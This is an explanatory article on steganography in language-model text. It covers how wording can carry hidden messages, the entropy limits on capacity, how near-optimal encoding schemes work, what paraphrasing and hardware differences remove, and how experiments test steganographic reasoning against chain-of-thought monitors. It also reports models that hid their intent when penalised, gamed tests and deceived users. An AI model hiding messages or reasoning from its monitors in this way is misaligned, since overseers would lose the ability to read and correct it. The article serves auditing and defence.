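# Hidden information in the wording of language-model text: how much it can carry, what removes it and how it can be detected

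## Background: how the same meaning can carry different messages

A text carries information through its meaning, and it can carry more through the choice among wordings that share that meaning. Most readers overlook this choice, so a writer who controls the wording can pass a message to a partner who knows where to look, while everyone else reads an ordinary letter or report. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something innocent-looking so that nobody notices it is there. The practice is old, but it now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the people responsible for these models increasingly check on them by reading what they write.

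### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training) produce a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature T sets how strongly the high scores dominate. Separate software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the weights again.

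Suppose the text so far is "On Friday the shop will". The weights might give "close" a probability of 0.48, "shut" 0.47 and all other options a combined 0.05. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "close" if the number is below 0.48 and "shut" if it is between 0.48 and 0.95. The choice between the two words therefore depends on the random number, not on anything about the shop.

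Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes input for later tokens, so the model can do a calculation in steps when it is too long for one pass through the weights. Overseers can also read the chain of thought. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model that read other models' chains of thought detected them subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that see only a model's actions.

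The readers are mostly models because people don't have time to read everything a widely used system writes, as Schulz (2025) notes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), say it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this monitoring alongside other methods and warn that it may be fragile. An OpenAI experiment showed one way it can fail. When training penalised "bad thoughts", the models stopped writing down their intent, but most of the misbehaviour continued.

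A semantic monitor is a person or model that judges a text by its meaning and does not examine its wording.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard example of hidden communication comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who described it in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects an encrypted message. Encryption alone doesn't help them, because it hides a message's content but not its existence, so they need to hide the real message in an innocent-looking letter, called a cover text. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts that Simmons used the story as a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The US and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities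 that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider what other information the other's equipment might secretly send.

A passive warden only reads the letters and acts if something looks wrong, while an active warden may also alter them. Twentieth-century postal censors were active wardens. They deleted lovers' X's from letters, shifted the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change had presumably disrupted a coded message, and the reply revealed that a code was in use.

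The same division applies to language models. A developer acts as a passive warden when a monitor reads the model's chain of thought and raises an alarm, and as an active warden when a second model paraphrases the text before anything else reads it.

Anderson and Petitcolas also assume that the warden knows the method of hiding and lacks only a secret key that Alice and Bob share. The formal definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) also uses a shared key, with one procedure to generate it, one to embed a message in a text and one to extract the message. The assumption is sensible for an auditor too, because a defence that works only until someone thinks of a particular trick gives little protection against a system that can search through many tricks during training.

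### One bit in a synonym

In the shop example, Alice and Bob agree in advance that "close" stands for 0 and "shut" for 1. Alice wants to tell Bob whether the night guard will be away, where 1 means yes, so she writes, "On Friday the shop will shut early." Willie reads the sentence, understands it and confirms that the shop does shut early on Friday. If she had written "close", he would have understood the same thing and found it just as true.

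Suppose Willie judges a text only by its meaning. The two sentences have the same meaning, so he reaches the same verdict whichever bit Alice sends. If he started at even odds on whether she was sending a 0 or a 1, he ends at even odds, however intelligent he is. To learn more, he must look at something other than the meaning.

If Alice normally writes "close" nine times in ten but her messages require "shut" half the time, a patient warden who counts words will notice. In the language model's case, though, the odds were already nearly even. If the software replaces its random draw between the two words with a message bit that itself looks random, as an encrypted bit does, each word will appear almost exactly as often as before, and counting will reveal almost nothing. Ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 messages, but the number of usable choices in a real text (its capacity) has to be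 measured.

Synonyms are the most obvious carrier of hidden information, but there are others. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022) lists ways to say "I'm hungry", from "My stomach is grumbling" to "It's time for lunch", along with punctuation, sentence structure, word order, spelling and capitalisation. Together these make up a text's surface form, which is everything about it that can change while the meaning stays the same. One commenter on Ray's post objected that such variants are not really equivalent, since people read mood and personality from them. That is right, and it leaves less room to hide information than a thesaurus would suggest, though it limits carriers such as the number of spaces after a full stop much less.

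### Messages, codes and hidden reasoning

Passing on a fact and working out a problem are different abilities, and evidence that a model has one is only weak evidence that it has the other. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three behaviours, and one of its test tasks shows the difference. The model receives a stream of numbers and keeps a running total, retaining only the remainder after division by 3. For the inputs 4, 7 and 2, the running totals are 1, 2 and 1.

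In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has. The prompt gives it the values 1, 2, 1, and the model only has to encode them in the wording of an ordinary answer to an unrelated question.

Encoded reasoning is working through a problem step by step in a form that readers cannot understand, whether or not the text looks suspicious. For example, a model adding 4, 7 and 2 could write each running total in a private code. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet. This counts as encoded reasoning even though the text is obviously not normal English.

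In steganographic reasoning, the model must both work out the totals step by step inside text that appears to be about something else and use what it has hidden. If it recorded a 1 in the wording of one sentence, it has to read that 1 back to arrive at the 2. Messaging doesn't require this second step, but the two are easy to confuse from outside. When Schulz and colleagues asked models to reason this way, the models often encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models had computed those few values internally and only written them down, which is messaging.

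Of the three, steganographic reasoning threatens chain-of-thought monitoring most directly. Some dangerous tasks may be too long for a model to complete without writing its steps down. If so, a monitor that finds no such steps in the chain of thought has evidence that the model is not carrying out the task, but steganography could hide the steps. When text is illegible, a monitor can at least tell that something is wrong. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

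Papers use these terms differently. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, define "encoded reasoning" as concealed reasoning, which is close to what Schulz and colleagues call "steganographic reasoning". Schulz's earlier roadmap uses "encoded reasoning" more broadly, to cover steganography, "alien reasoning" and linguistic drift, which is a gradual change in a model's written language during training with no attempt to conceal anything. Some researchers call a chain of thought "steganographic" when it is illegible but undisguised, and others prefer "opaque reasoning" for the whole family. A result about "encoded reasoning" can therefore mean that a model fooled a monitor or that it wrote nonsense and got the right answer, and readers may need to check what the experimenters asked the model to do to tell which.

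### Senders and receivers

Two parts of a language-model system can put a message into the text, so it is less clear who wrote the message than it is with a prisoner's letter.

One way wording can come to carry a hidden message is through the model's weights. Training can tie the choice between "close" and "shut" to some fact about the problem, so that the probability of each word changes with that fact. The model doesn't need to plan this. Ray stresses that it requires neither active deception nor a theory of mind, only training that rewards whatever helps and a language with several ways to say the same thing. "Sender" here means a position in a channel and doesn't imply intention.

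The other possible sender is the software that samples the tokens, which can influence which tokens are drawn without changing the model's weights. Watermarks, which mark text as the work of a particular system, commonly work this way, and Roger and Greenblatt adapted two watermarking methods to carry messages. The message determines which tokens become slightly more likely and which slightly less, and a detector later checks which message best fits the finished text. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a precedent from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet documents, apparently had word processors programmed to encode ministers' identities in the spacing between words. The software added this message to prose the ministers had written themselves. An auditor who examines only a model's weights would miss this kind of sender, and has to test the system as deployed.

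There are more possible receivers:

- The same model, later in the same text. Roger and Greenblatt trained a model to open its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for a different election year, and then to use that year in choosing its answer.
- Another model, such as a second agent on the same task. If it is a copy of the sender, the two share their weights, and those can do the work of a secret key without any prior meeting.
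- A person who knows the code. This is the classic case, and the likeliest one when somebody has tampered with the sampling software.
- A model that developers later train on the text. It need not decode anything. Training fits its weights to the patterns in the wording, including patterns that no human reader noticed. Ray's scenario has a model's successful chains of thought going back into its own training data, so that sender and receiver are successive versions of one system.

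Where a developer must intervene depends on who receives the hidden message. An active warden is useful only between the two prisoners. If the text goes to a person or a second model, the developer can rewrite it once before delivering it. If the receiver is the same model a few sentences later, rewriting the finished transcript is too late, so Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points while the model is still producing it.

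### Unwritten and untrue reasoning

Two other problems also defeat a reader of chains of thought, and neither involves hidden messages.

A model can work something out without writing it down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 frontier models filler tokens irrelevant to the task, and accuracy rose for many of them, by up to 13 percentage points. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint while doing its main task as accurately as before. Schulz's roadmap explains that meaningless text can help because each extra token, whatever it is, gives the model another position at which to compute in parallel. This computation happens in the model's internal activity, so decoding the filler would not recover it.

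Language models are getting better at reasoning without writing down the steps. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model in the tests could solve problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to stronger base models and to some changes of architecture, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Because models can reason this way, a test that finds no hidden messages in a model's text does not rule out unwritten reasoning.

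Written reasoning can also be untrue, as when a model reaches its answer one way and writes out a justification that played no part in it. In that case the meaning of the text is false, but the choice between words such as "close" and "shut" carries no hidden message. Schulz, drawing on work by Emmons and colleagues, separates chains of thought that the model needs to reach its answer from those it could do without. The evidence so far is that current models report the reasoning they need fairly faithfully, while the rest may have no bearing on the answer. The distinction also matters for hidden reasoning, because a concealed calculation that the model does not need does not undermine the argument from absence.

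### What an auditor has to ask

Someone deciding whether a model's text carries hidden information can answer the questions in this order, because the early answers determine how much work the later questions need.

1. Who could be sending, who could be receiving, and what does the receiver know that the auditor does not?
2. How many bits could the wording carry to that receiver, and how many would it take to do harm? A single bit can say "go". Working through a long problem takes many more.
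3. Can this model, or the software around it, hide a message when someone sets it to the task? Can it reason in hidden form?
4. Has anything in the model's training rewarded it for doing so?
5. What can fixed rules and paraphrasing strip out before the text reaches the receiver, and what gets through?
6. Do semantic monitors or statistical tests find anything in the text, and does the model do worse when someone changes the wording and keeps the meaning?
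7. If the text gives no sign, does hidden content show in what the receiver does afterwards, or in the sender's internal activations?
8. Will anyone train another model on this text?

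## Estimating how much information wording can carry

How much hidden information a text can carry depends on what else its writer could have written. A choice between two words that fit equally well can carry one bit, while a word with no alternative carries none. Entropy measures this freedom of choice. On average, a text cannot carry more hidden bits than its entropy and remain statistically ordinary.

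### Entropy as the ceiling

For a single token, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is again the probability of token i. The quantity −log₂ p(i) is the token's surprisal: 1 bit for a token with probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. Entropy is the average surprisal. If four tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then

H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

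The entropy of a whole text is the sum over its tokens, with each token's probabilities taken after the tokens before it.

Entropy is a limit because the receiver has to work back from the text to the message. Two messages that produce the same text look the same to the receiver, so the sender needs at least as many distinguishable texts as messages. Write M for the message, T for the text and K for the shared key. The number of bits that the text gives the key's holder about the message, I(M;T|K), then obeys

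I(M;T|K) ≤ H(T|K) ≤ H(T).

If texts with hidden messages are to occur with the same frequencies as ordinary texts, H(T) is simply the entropy of ordinary text.

A sender who drops that condition can use A, B, C and D equally often, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits per token instead of 1.75. But C and D then appear twice as often as they should and A half as often, and a warden who counts tokens will detect the difference.

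The entropy of a language model's text includes choices of meaning as well as wording. "On Friday the shop will" might continue with "close early" or "open late", which mean different things, but the freedom to choose between them still counts toward the total. If the answer has to report that the shop closes early, only the entropy among wordings of that meaning is available. An auditor who measures the full entropy therefore overestimates how much wording alone can carry. This is usually the safer error, because a semantic monitor may also fail to flag a choice between two innocent meanings, such as which of two restaurants to recommend.

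### Putting a message in place of the random draw

The sampling software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch of that range contains it. With the four tokens above, A's stretch runs from 0 to 1/2, B's from 1/2 to 3/4, C's from 3/4 to 7/8 and D's from 7/8 to 1. In binary, every number in A's stretch begins with 0.0, every number in B's with 0.10, every number in C's with 0.110 and every number in D's with 0.111.

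Suppose the sender has a secret that begins 110010. The software uses the secret as the digits after the point instead of drawing a random number. They begin 110, so it writes C. If the same four options come up again, the next digit, 0, gives A, and the last two, 10, give B. The receiver runs the same model over the same text and converts C, A and B back into 110, 0 and 10.

As with "close" and "shut", encrypting the secret ensures that each token appears exactly as often as it would have anyway, because an encrypted secret begins with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each. Each A uses up one digit of the secret, each B two, and each C or D three. The average is 1.75 digits per token, which equals the entropy.

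Real probabilities are rarely such simple fractions, so practical schemes narrow a range instead. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example in which a 16-bit message is the whole number 20,219, in a range from 0 to 65,536. The most likely first token has probability 0.65, so it is assigned the lowest 65% of the range, up to 42,598.4. Because 20,219 lies in that part, the software writes the token, keeps only that part of the range and divides it among the candidates for the next token. It repeats this until the range singles out 20,219.

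Each token multiplies the range's width by its probability. A token with probability 1/2 halves the range and carries one bit of the message, while a token that was almost certain hardly narrows it. A message of n bits therefore takes about n/H tokens, where H is the average entropy per token in bits.

This simple version has two small faults. Because the message is a whole number, the first token is chosen for 42,599 of the 65,536 possible messages, which is not exactly 65%, and the error grows as the range narrows. The same message digits also influence several draws in a row, and reused randomness can leave patterns. Yan and Murawaki remove both faults by mixing in fresh random numbers at every token. The sender and the receiver each generate these numbers from their shared key.

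### What "secure" means

Researchers use two definitions of security for such schemes. Christian Cachin proposed one in 1998. It compares the distribution of ordinary texts, P_c, with the distribution of texts that hide something, P_s, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P_c‖P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log₂ [P_c(x) / P_s(x)]

The sum runs over all possible texts x. A scheme is perfectly secure when the divergence D is zero, and then neither more text nor more computing power helps the warden. The sender who uses A, B, C and D equally often has a divergence of 0.25 bits per token, which is the average evidence the warden gains from each token. After 40 tokens the warden has about 10 bits, enough to shift the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

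Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn published the other definition in 2002, and it considers only wardens with realistic computing power. Let A be any program that runs in a feasible time (formally, polynomial time) and outputs 1 when it judges that a text hides a message. The scheme is computationally secure if

|Pr[A(x_s) = 1] − Pr[A(x_c) = 1]| < negl(λ)

for every such program. Here x_s is a text with a message, x_c is one without, λ is usually the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. The program, in other words, raises the alarm almost equally often on guilty and innocent texts. The test is a hard one for the sender. As Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, set it out, the warden may even choose the hidden messages, and as before lacks only the key.

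The two definitions are closer in practice than they look. A working scheme stretches a short key into a long stream of pseudorandom numbers, and a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key. Papers that report zero divergence for such a scheme treat the stream as truly random, but the finished system offers only computational security.

When applied to language models, both definitions assume that the sender and receiver share a key and know the exact probabilities of ordinary text. The second assumption fails for human prose because nobody has an exact model of how people write. Yan and Murawaki show that the distance between hidden-message text and real ordinary text is at most the distance between real text and the model's text, plus whatever the scheme adds. The security proofs deal only with what the scheme adds. A prisoner who had GPT-2 write his letters could therefore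 use a perfect scheme and still be caught, because GPT-2's text differs from what a prisoner would write.

A chatbot's ordinary text is the model's own output, so the distance from real text to the model's text is zero. The assumption that the two match, which is unrealistic for human letters, therefore holds almost automatically. This is unfavourable for an auditor because it limits what any statistical test of the text alone can find.

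### How close working schemes come to the limit

Yan and Murawaki tested their scheme and six others on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it the first ten words of each of 1,000 web texts and hid a random 128-bit message in each continuation. Their scheme hid 5.93 bits per token, which was 99.98% of the entropy. This utilisation stayed near 100% for messages from 32 to 8,192 bits. They have not rigorously proved that it must, but the measurements leave little doubt. Among earlier schemes that also leave the model's probabilities unchanged, SparSamp reached 97%, and Discop reached 39% or 95% depending on whether it sorted the tokens first.

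The weaker schemes lose capacity because they decode each token by itself. If a token has a probability of 0.9, most messages lead to it, and it can transmit only the digits that all those messages share, which may be none. Pang and Bai give a guaranteed minimum of H/2 − 1/2 bits per token for Meteor, a 2021 scheme, where H is the entropy. This minimum reaches zero when the entropy falls to 1 bit. Newer schemes let the receiver use later tokens to work out digits that one token leaves ambiguous.

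Modern chat models often have less than 1 bit of entropy per token. Pang and Bai tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 user instructions. With ordinary sampling, entropy was 0.82 bits per token for Mistral, 1.56 for Qwen2 and 0.62 for Llama 3. Their scheme used 98 to 99% of the available entropy. With schemes this close to the limit, a text's capacity is, for practical purposes, its entropy. The gap between these models and GPT-2 is far larger than the differences between good schemes, though it isn't a controlled comparison because the prompts differed as well as the models.

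Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, also attribute the small payloads of modern models to low entropy. Every scheme they tried hid less in text from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in text from Qwen2.5. When they used Discop to hide news items, the payload fell from 5.4% of the text's length with Qwen2.5 to 3.4% with the distilled model. Their own scheme carried roughly three times the payload of the others. This doesn't break the entropy limit, because they measure the secret's length before compressing it, and good compression lets the same number of hidden bits represent more letters. Their scheme also departs from the model's own probabilities, and they acknowledge that its security is unproved.

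Low-entropy text, in which the next token is easy to predict, can carry even less hidden information. If the next token has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so a sender needs about twelve such tokens to hide one bit. Yan and Murawaki give the example of "coli", which is almost certain to follow *E.* in the name of the bacterium. A crude scheme that forces a message bit into that position will sometimes produce a different word, and readers will notice.

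Computer code and fixed formats have many positions like this, such as closing brackets, keywords and the field names in a form. They also have freer positions, including variable names, comments and the order of independent statements, so the entropy of a particular kind of file has to be measured rather than guessed from how rigid it looks.

The operator's sampling settings also affect capacity. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token, so there is no random draw for a hidden message to replace. Excluding unlikely tokens also reduces entropy. In one experiment in *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), restricting the choice to the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability reduced a model's entropy from 7.78 to 4.20 bits per token. The capacity of the paper's scheme fell from 84 to 33 bits per thousand tokens.

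### The cost of surviving edits and different hardware

These near-perfect figures come from experiments in which the receiver could reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly and read an unaltered text. Neither condition is safe to assume outside the laboratory. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (August 2026), which covers 148 ways to hide messages and 60 ways to detect them, lists "computational indeterminism" and "tokenization inconsistency" among the field's open problems.

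Computational indeterminism means that two computers running the same model get slightly different numbers, because they add up long sums in different orders. In *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026), switching to a different type of graphics processor, with the same model and settings, changed the token probabilities by only about 1%. Yet two exact schemes, Discop and arithmetic coding (a relative of the range method above), decoded every message on the original processor and none on the other. Even on the same processor, they failed almost completely when the receiver scored the text in one pass instead of token by token. After one wrong step, the receiver's range is in the wrong place and the rest of the message is decoded incorrectly.

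Running the sender and receiver at very high numerical precision solved the problem, but only when their set-ups matched. A receiver running at ordinary single precision decoded at most 0.5% of the messages.

Fleshman's scheme tolerates such differences but loses about 60% of the entropy. For 256-bit messages, it hid 0.37 to 0.43 bits per token, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 for the exact schemes and 0.002 to 0.044 for earlier tolerant schemes. Given enough text, Fleshman's scheme decoded every test message, including when the receiver ran a different company's model. Mismatched hardware therefore rules out the most efficient hidden channels, but an auditor shouldn't count on it to block the others.

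Tokenization inconsistency arises because the receiver gets a string of characters and has to split it into tokens again. The sender's software might write "hello" as two tokens, "hel" and "lo", while the receiver's software reads it as one. The survey compares six remedies. Most change the model's probabilities or fail to guarantee correct decoding, and the one that avoids both faults needs more computation.

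Making a hidden message survive deliberate edits reduces capacity far more than making it survive rounding errors. Qi and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Their receiver still extracted more than 80% of the message correctly after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, while schemes without protection failed almost entirely. But their scheme carried only 84 bits per thousand tokens in text with 7.78 bits of entropy per token, about 1% of the limit set by the entropy. An earlier robust scheme that they tested carried 14 bits per thousand tokens at 3.48 bits of entropy per token, about 0.4% of the limit.

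The 1% figure is for one design, which repeats the same bits in at least three places. A better error-correcting code could well raise the amount that survives editing, as Fleshman's did for hardware, but it can't exceed the entropy limit, which is proven. An auditor who needs a safe number should start from the entropy and subtract only what tests show a given defence removes.

### Editing a text that already exists

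Before language models could write convincing prose, a sender had to alter an existing text. The survey sorts these older methods into changes of format (spaces, punctuation, layout), word substitutions, and sentence rewriting. They take little computation but have low capacity, because a text has a limited number of places where a change goes unnoticed. They also lack a proof of security, because nobody knows the exact probability that the original author would have chosen "shut" over "close", so the sender can't match it.

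In the sentence "On Friday the shop will close early," an editor can swap "close" for "shut" and perhaps move "On Friday" to the end. These two choices can encode 2 bits. A program that generates a sentence of the same length (about eight tokens) from scratch can encode between 5 and 13 bits at the entropies Pang and Bai measured. Most of the difference arises because the program can write about something other than the shop's closing time.

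A model's answers can fall anywhere between these cases. If the user asked for a story, the model can use almost all of the text's entropy to hide information. If a monitor checks each step of a proof against a known solution, the model can vary only synonyms, order and layout, much like the editor. In that second case, the published capacity figures for generative schemes are too high because they don't separate wording from content, and nobody in this literature has measured by how much.

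### From tokens to pages

An auditor usually has a file rather than a token count, so a rate per byte is more useful than a rate per token. Roger and Greenblatt give the average length and entropy of answers that Llama2-7B-Chat wrote to two sets of questions. For open-ended instructions, the average answer had 783 bits of entropy in 1,274 bytes, or roughly 615 bits per thousand bytes. A thousand bytes is about 170 words of English, since one byte is about one character. For mathematics problems, the average answer had 521 bits in 807 bytes, or about 645 bits per thousand. The mathematics answers had less entropy in total only because they were shorter, so a structured subject doesn't guarantee a lower rate.

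The other results can be converted in the same way by assuming that a token averages four bytes, a common rule of thumb for English. The last column of the table is therefore approximate.

| Source | Text and scheme | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits per 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, exact probabilities | 5.93 | 5.93 | 1,480 |
| Pang and Bai | Qwen2, exact probabilities | 1.59 | 1.60 | 400 |
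| Pang and Bai | Mistral, exact probabilities | 0.80 | 0.79 | 200 |
| Pang and Bai | Llama 3, exact probabilities | 0.67 | 0.67 | 170 |
| Fleshman | Three chat models, tolerates different hardware | about 1 | 0.37–0.43 | 90–110 |
| Qi and colleagues | Diffusion model, tolerates edits | 7.78 | 0.084 | 20 |

These rates suit short secrets better than large files. To smuggle out a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) at 615 bits per thousand bytes, a sender would need 13 megabytes of text, or more than two million words, which is noticeable for its volume alone. A 128-bit encryption key fits into about 190 tokens of Llama 3's output, which is a few paragraphs.

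Wording needs to carry very little information to support hidden reasoning. Each step of the running total in Schulz and colleagues' task has three possible values, so encoding a step takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Roger and Greenblatt's code of 18 opening sentences carried 4.2 bits, about 0.5% of the entropy in an average open-ended answer. A model could therefore use that entropy very inefficiently and still encode enough information for such uses.

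### Why the ceiling is not a forecast

The schemes in the table are programs separate from the model. They read the exact probability of every token, hold a secret key, do precise arithmetic on long numbers and control the random sampling. A model that hides information through its own choice of words has none of these abilities. It has to work out in its internal activations which word stands for the next bit, while also writing a good answer, and it can only make that word more likely to be sampled. If the receiver is also a model, it has to recognise the code without these abilities too.

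Roger and Greenblatt built their hiding schemes as programs so that they could test defences against senders at least as strong as a real model. A program can use long chains of computation, seeds that both sides agreed on beforehand and the results of hundreds of hours of human experimentation. They also warn that a much more capable model might one day outperform such programs after long training, by exploiting irregularities of language that no human programmer could put into words. If so, models would come closer to the entropy limit than today's tests suggest, but they could not pass it without changing the statistics of the text.

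When a model sends hidden information through its weights, the entropy of its own word probabilities understates how much it can send. Suppose training has tied the choice between "shut" and "close" so firmly to the night guard's plans that the model is nearly certain which to write. An auditor who reads the model's probabilities finds almost no entropy at that word and concludes that it can't carry information, yet a receiver who hasn't seen the prompt learns a full bit from it. For the same reason, setting the temperature to zero stops the sampling software from sending information but doesn't stop the weights from doing so.

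What counts is how unpredictable the text is to someone in the receiver's position who doesn't know the code. The auditor can estimate this with a second, trusted model. It gets only the context that the receiver would have, and the auditor adds up −log₂ p over the tokens of the suspect text. If Q is the true distribution of the texts and P is the trusted model's, the average of that sum is

H(Q) + D(Q‖P).

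The divergence D is never negative, so over many texts the average can't fall below the true entropy, however poor the trusted model is. A poor model gives a looser upper bound. Unusual wording also raises the total, so the estimate remains valid even if the sender doesn't try to look ordinary.

To find out how much of that room a sender actually uses, the experimenter has to send known messages and see what arrives. Roger and Greenblatt count how often the receiver recovers an n-bit message perfectly. If that happens in a fraction f of the trials, and a failed attempt tells the receiver nothing, the capacity is

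C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

For a single bit that gets through 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.53 bits rather than 0.9, because the receiver can't tell which tenth of the messages is wrong. At 50% it gives zero, because the receiver could do as well by guessing. For a 30-bit message that arrives intact half the time, it gives 14 bits. The formula tends to underestimate, since it doesn't count the information in a message that arrives with one wrong digit.

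Roger and Greenblatt tried to hide at most 30 bits per answer with schemes that relied on instructions to a model, without access to its probabilities. This was about 4% of the 783 bits in an open-ended answer. Paraphrasing reduced the information that got through to around 3 bits per kilobyte.

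## Testing whether a model can hide messages or reasoning

Only experiments can show how much of a text's entropy a model can use to hide information through its own choice of words. Researchers explain a code to a model or train it to use one, then test how much of the hidden content a receiver can recover and whether a monitor detects anything.

These tests measure what a model can do with strong encouragement, so a failure can be more informative than a success. If a model can't reason in hidden form even when researchers give it a code and reward it for using it, it probably isn't doing so spontaneously. A success shows that the model can reason this way when encouraged, but not whether it would do so unasked.

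### How a sound test is built

Schulz and colleagues give a model an ordinary request, such as a real user's question to a chatbot, and a hidden task to do at the same time. They also give it a rule for recording the hidden task's intermediate results in the surface form of its answer, such as its formatting or spacing. The model writes the answer and adds a final line with the result of the hidden task. The researchers remove that line before a monitor reads the text.

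They also switch off the model's chain of thought, so it can keep notes only in the visible answer. Otherwise it could do the hidden task in its chain of thought and copy the results into the answer, which would be hiding a message rather than hiding reasoning.

In the simplest hidden task, the model tracks a state that is either 0 or 1 and starts at 0. An instruction of 1 flips the state, and an instruction of 0 leaves it unchanged. For the instructions 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the states are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Suppose the model hides these five values in an answer about train times and correctly reports the final state as 1. This could be steganographic reasoning, but an experimenter must first rule out several simpler explanations.

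The model may have guessed. A model that guesses will be right half the time when there are two possible states and a fifth of the time when there are five. Small samples can mislead, because a model that guesses on 50 two-state problems will score 60% or more about one time in ten.

A more serious possibility is that the model worked out the answer internally and merely wrote it down. To measure how well it can do this, the researchers give it the hidden task alone and make it answer immediately, with no written steps. Only accuracy above this baseline suggests that the hidden notes helped. The baseline can be well above chance. On ten-step sequences, the models nearly solved the two-state task without writing anything, so notes could improve their scores only slightly.

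The baseline doesn't rule out every form of internal calculation, because a long visible answer gives the model extra token positions at which to compute, as the filler did in Baherwani and colleagues' tests. A stricter test would add a control in which the model writes an ordinary answer of the same length, with no hidden notes, before giving the result of the hidden task.

Experimenters can also choose a hidden task that is hard for a model to do internally. In the two-state task, the final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a model can count the flips in parallel because their order doesn't matter. Schulz and colleagues' harder task is a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups, at positions 0 to 4. One instruction rotates the cups, moving each up one position and the last to position 0. The other swaps the cups at positions 0 and 1 and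 those at positions 3 and 4. The order of these instructions matters, because a ball that starts at position 0 ends at 0 if the cups are rotated and then swapped, but at 2 if they are swapped and then rotated.

The mathematical reason for choosing this game is that tracking the ball is probably harder than counting flips. Counting flips is in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Tracking the ball is complete for NC¹, a class that most theorists believe is larger. If they are right, a model of fixed size can track the ball internally for only a limited number of steps, and must write down the ball's position on longer sequences. The theory doesn't give the limit for any particular model, so a ten-step test still needs a measured baseline.

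A model that fails at steganographic reasoning may find the shell game too hard in any form, or it may be unable to apply the code. The researchers therefore test the same models on ordinary written reasoning, messaging and encoded reasoning as controls. If a model can do all three but not steganographic reasoning, the difficulty lies in combining them.

The monitor is meant to catch a model that succeeds by writing out its working in plain view. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each text from 1 to 10 for content that didn't serve the visible task, and the researchers counted a text as covert if it scored 3 or less. They also checked that the monitor gave low scores to ordinary answers and high scores to answers with conspicuous insertions. A statistical test might still detect the code in a text that is covert by this measure.

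### Accuracy at each step and corrupted values

A model that reasons through its hidden notes needs only the previous value and the next instruction to work out each new value, so its accuracy should stay roughly constant along the sequence. A model that works internally has to do more of the calculation at once for each later value, so its accuracy will start high and then fall to chance. This difference doesn't show in the average accuracy, so Schulz and colleagues also report accuracy at each step.

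They also change one hidden value and let the model continue. In the example above, the true states are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the experimenter changes the second value to 1, a model that relies on its notes will continue with 1, 0, 0 and report a final state of 0. A model that has worked out the answer internally will return to the true values and report 1. A model may also produce values that fit neither sequence, which suggests that it needed the notes but couldn't recover from the error in them.

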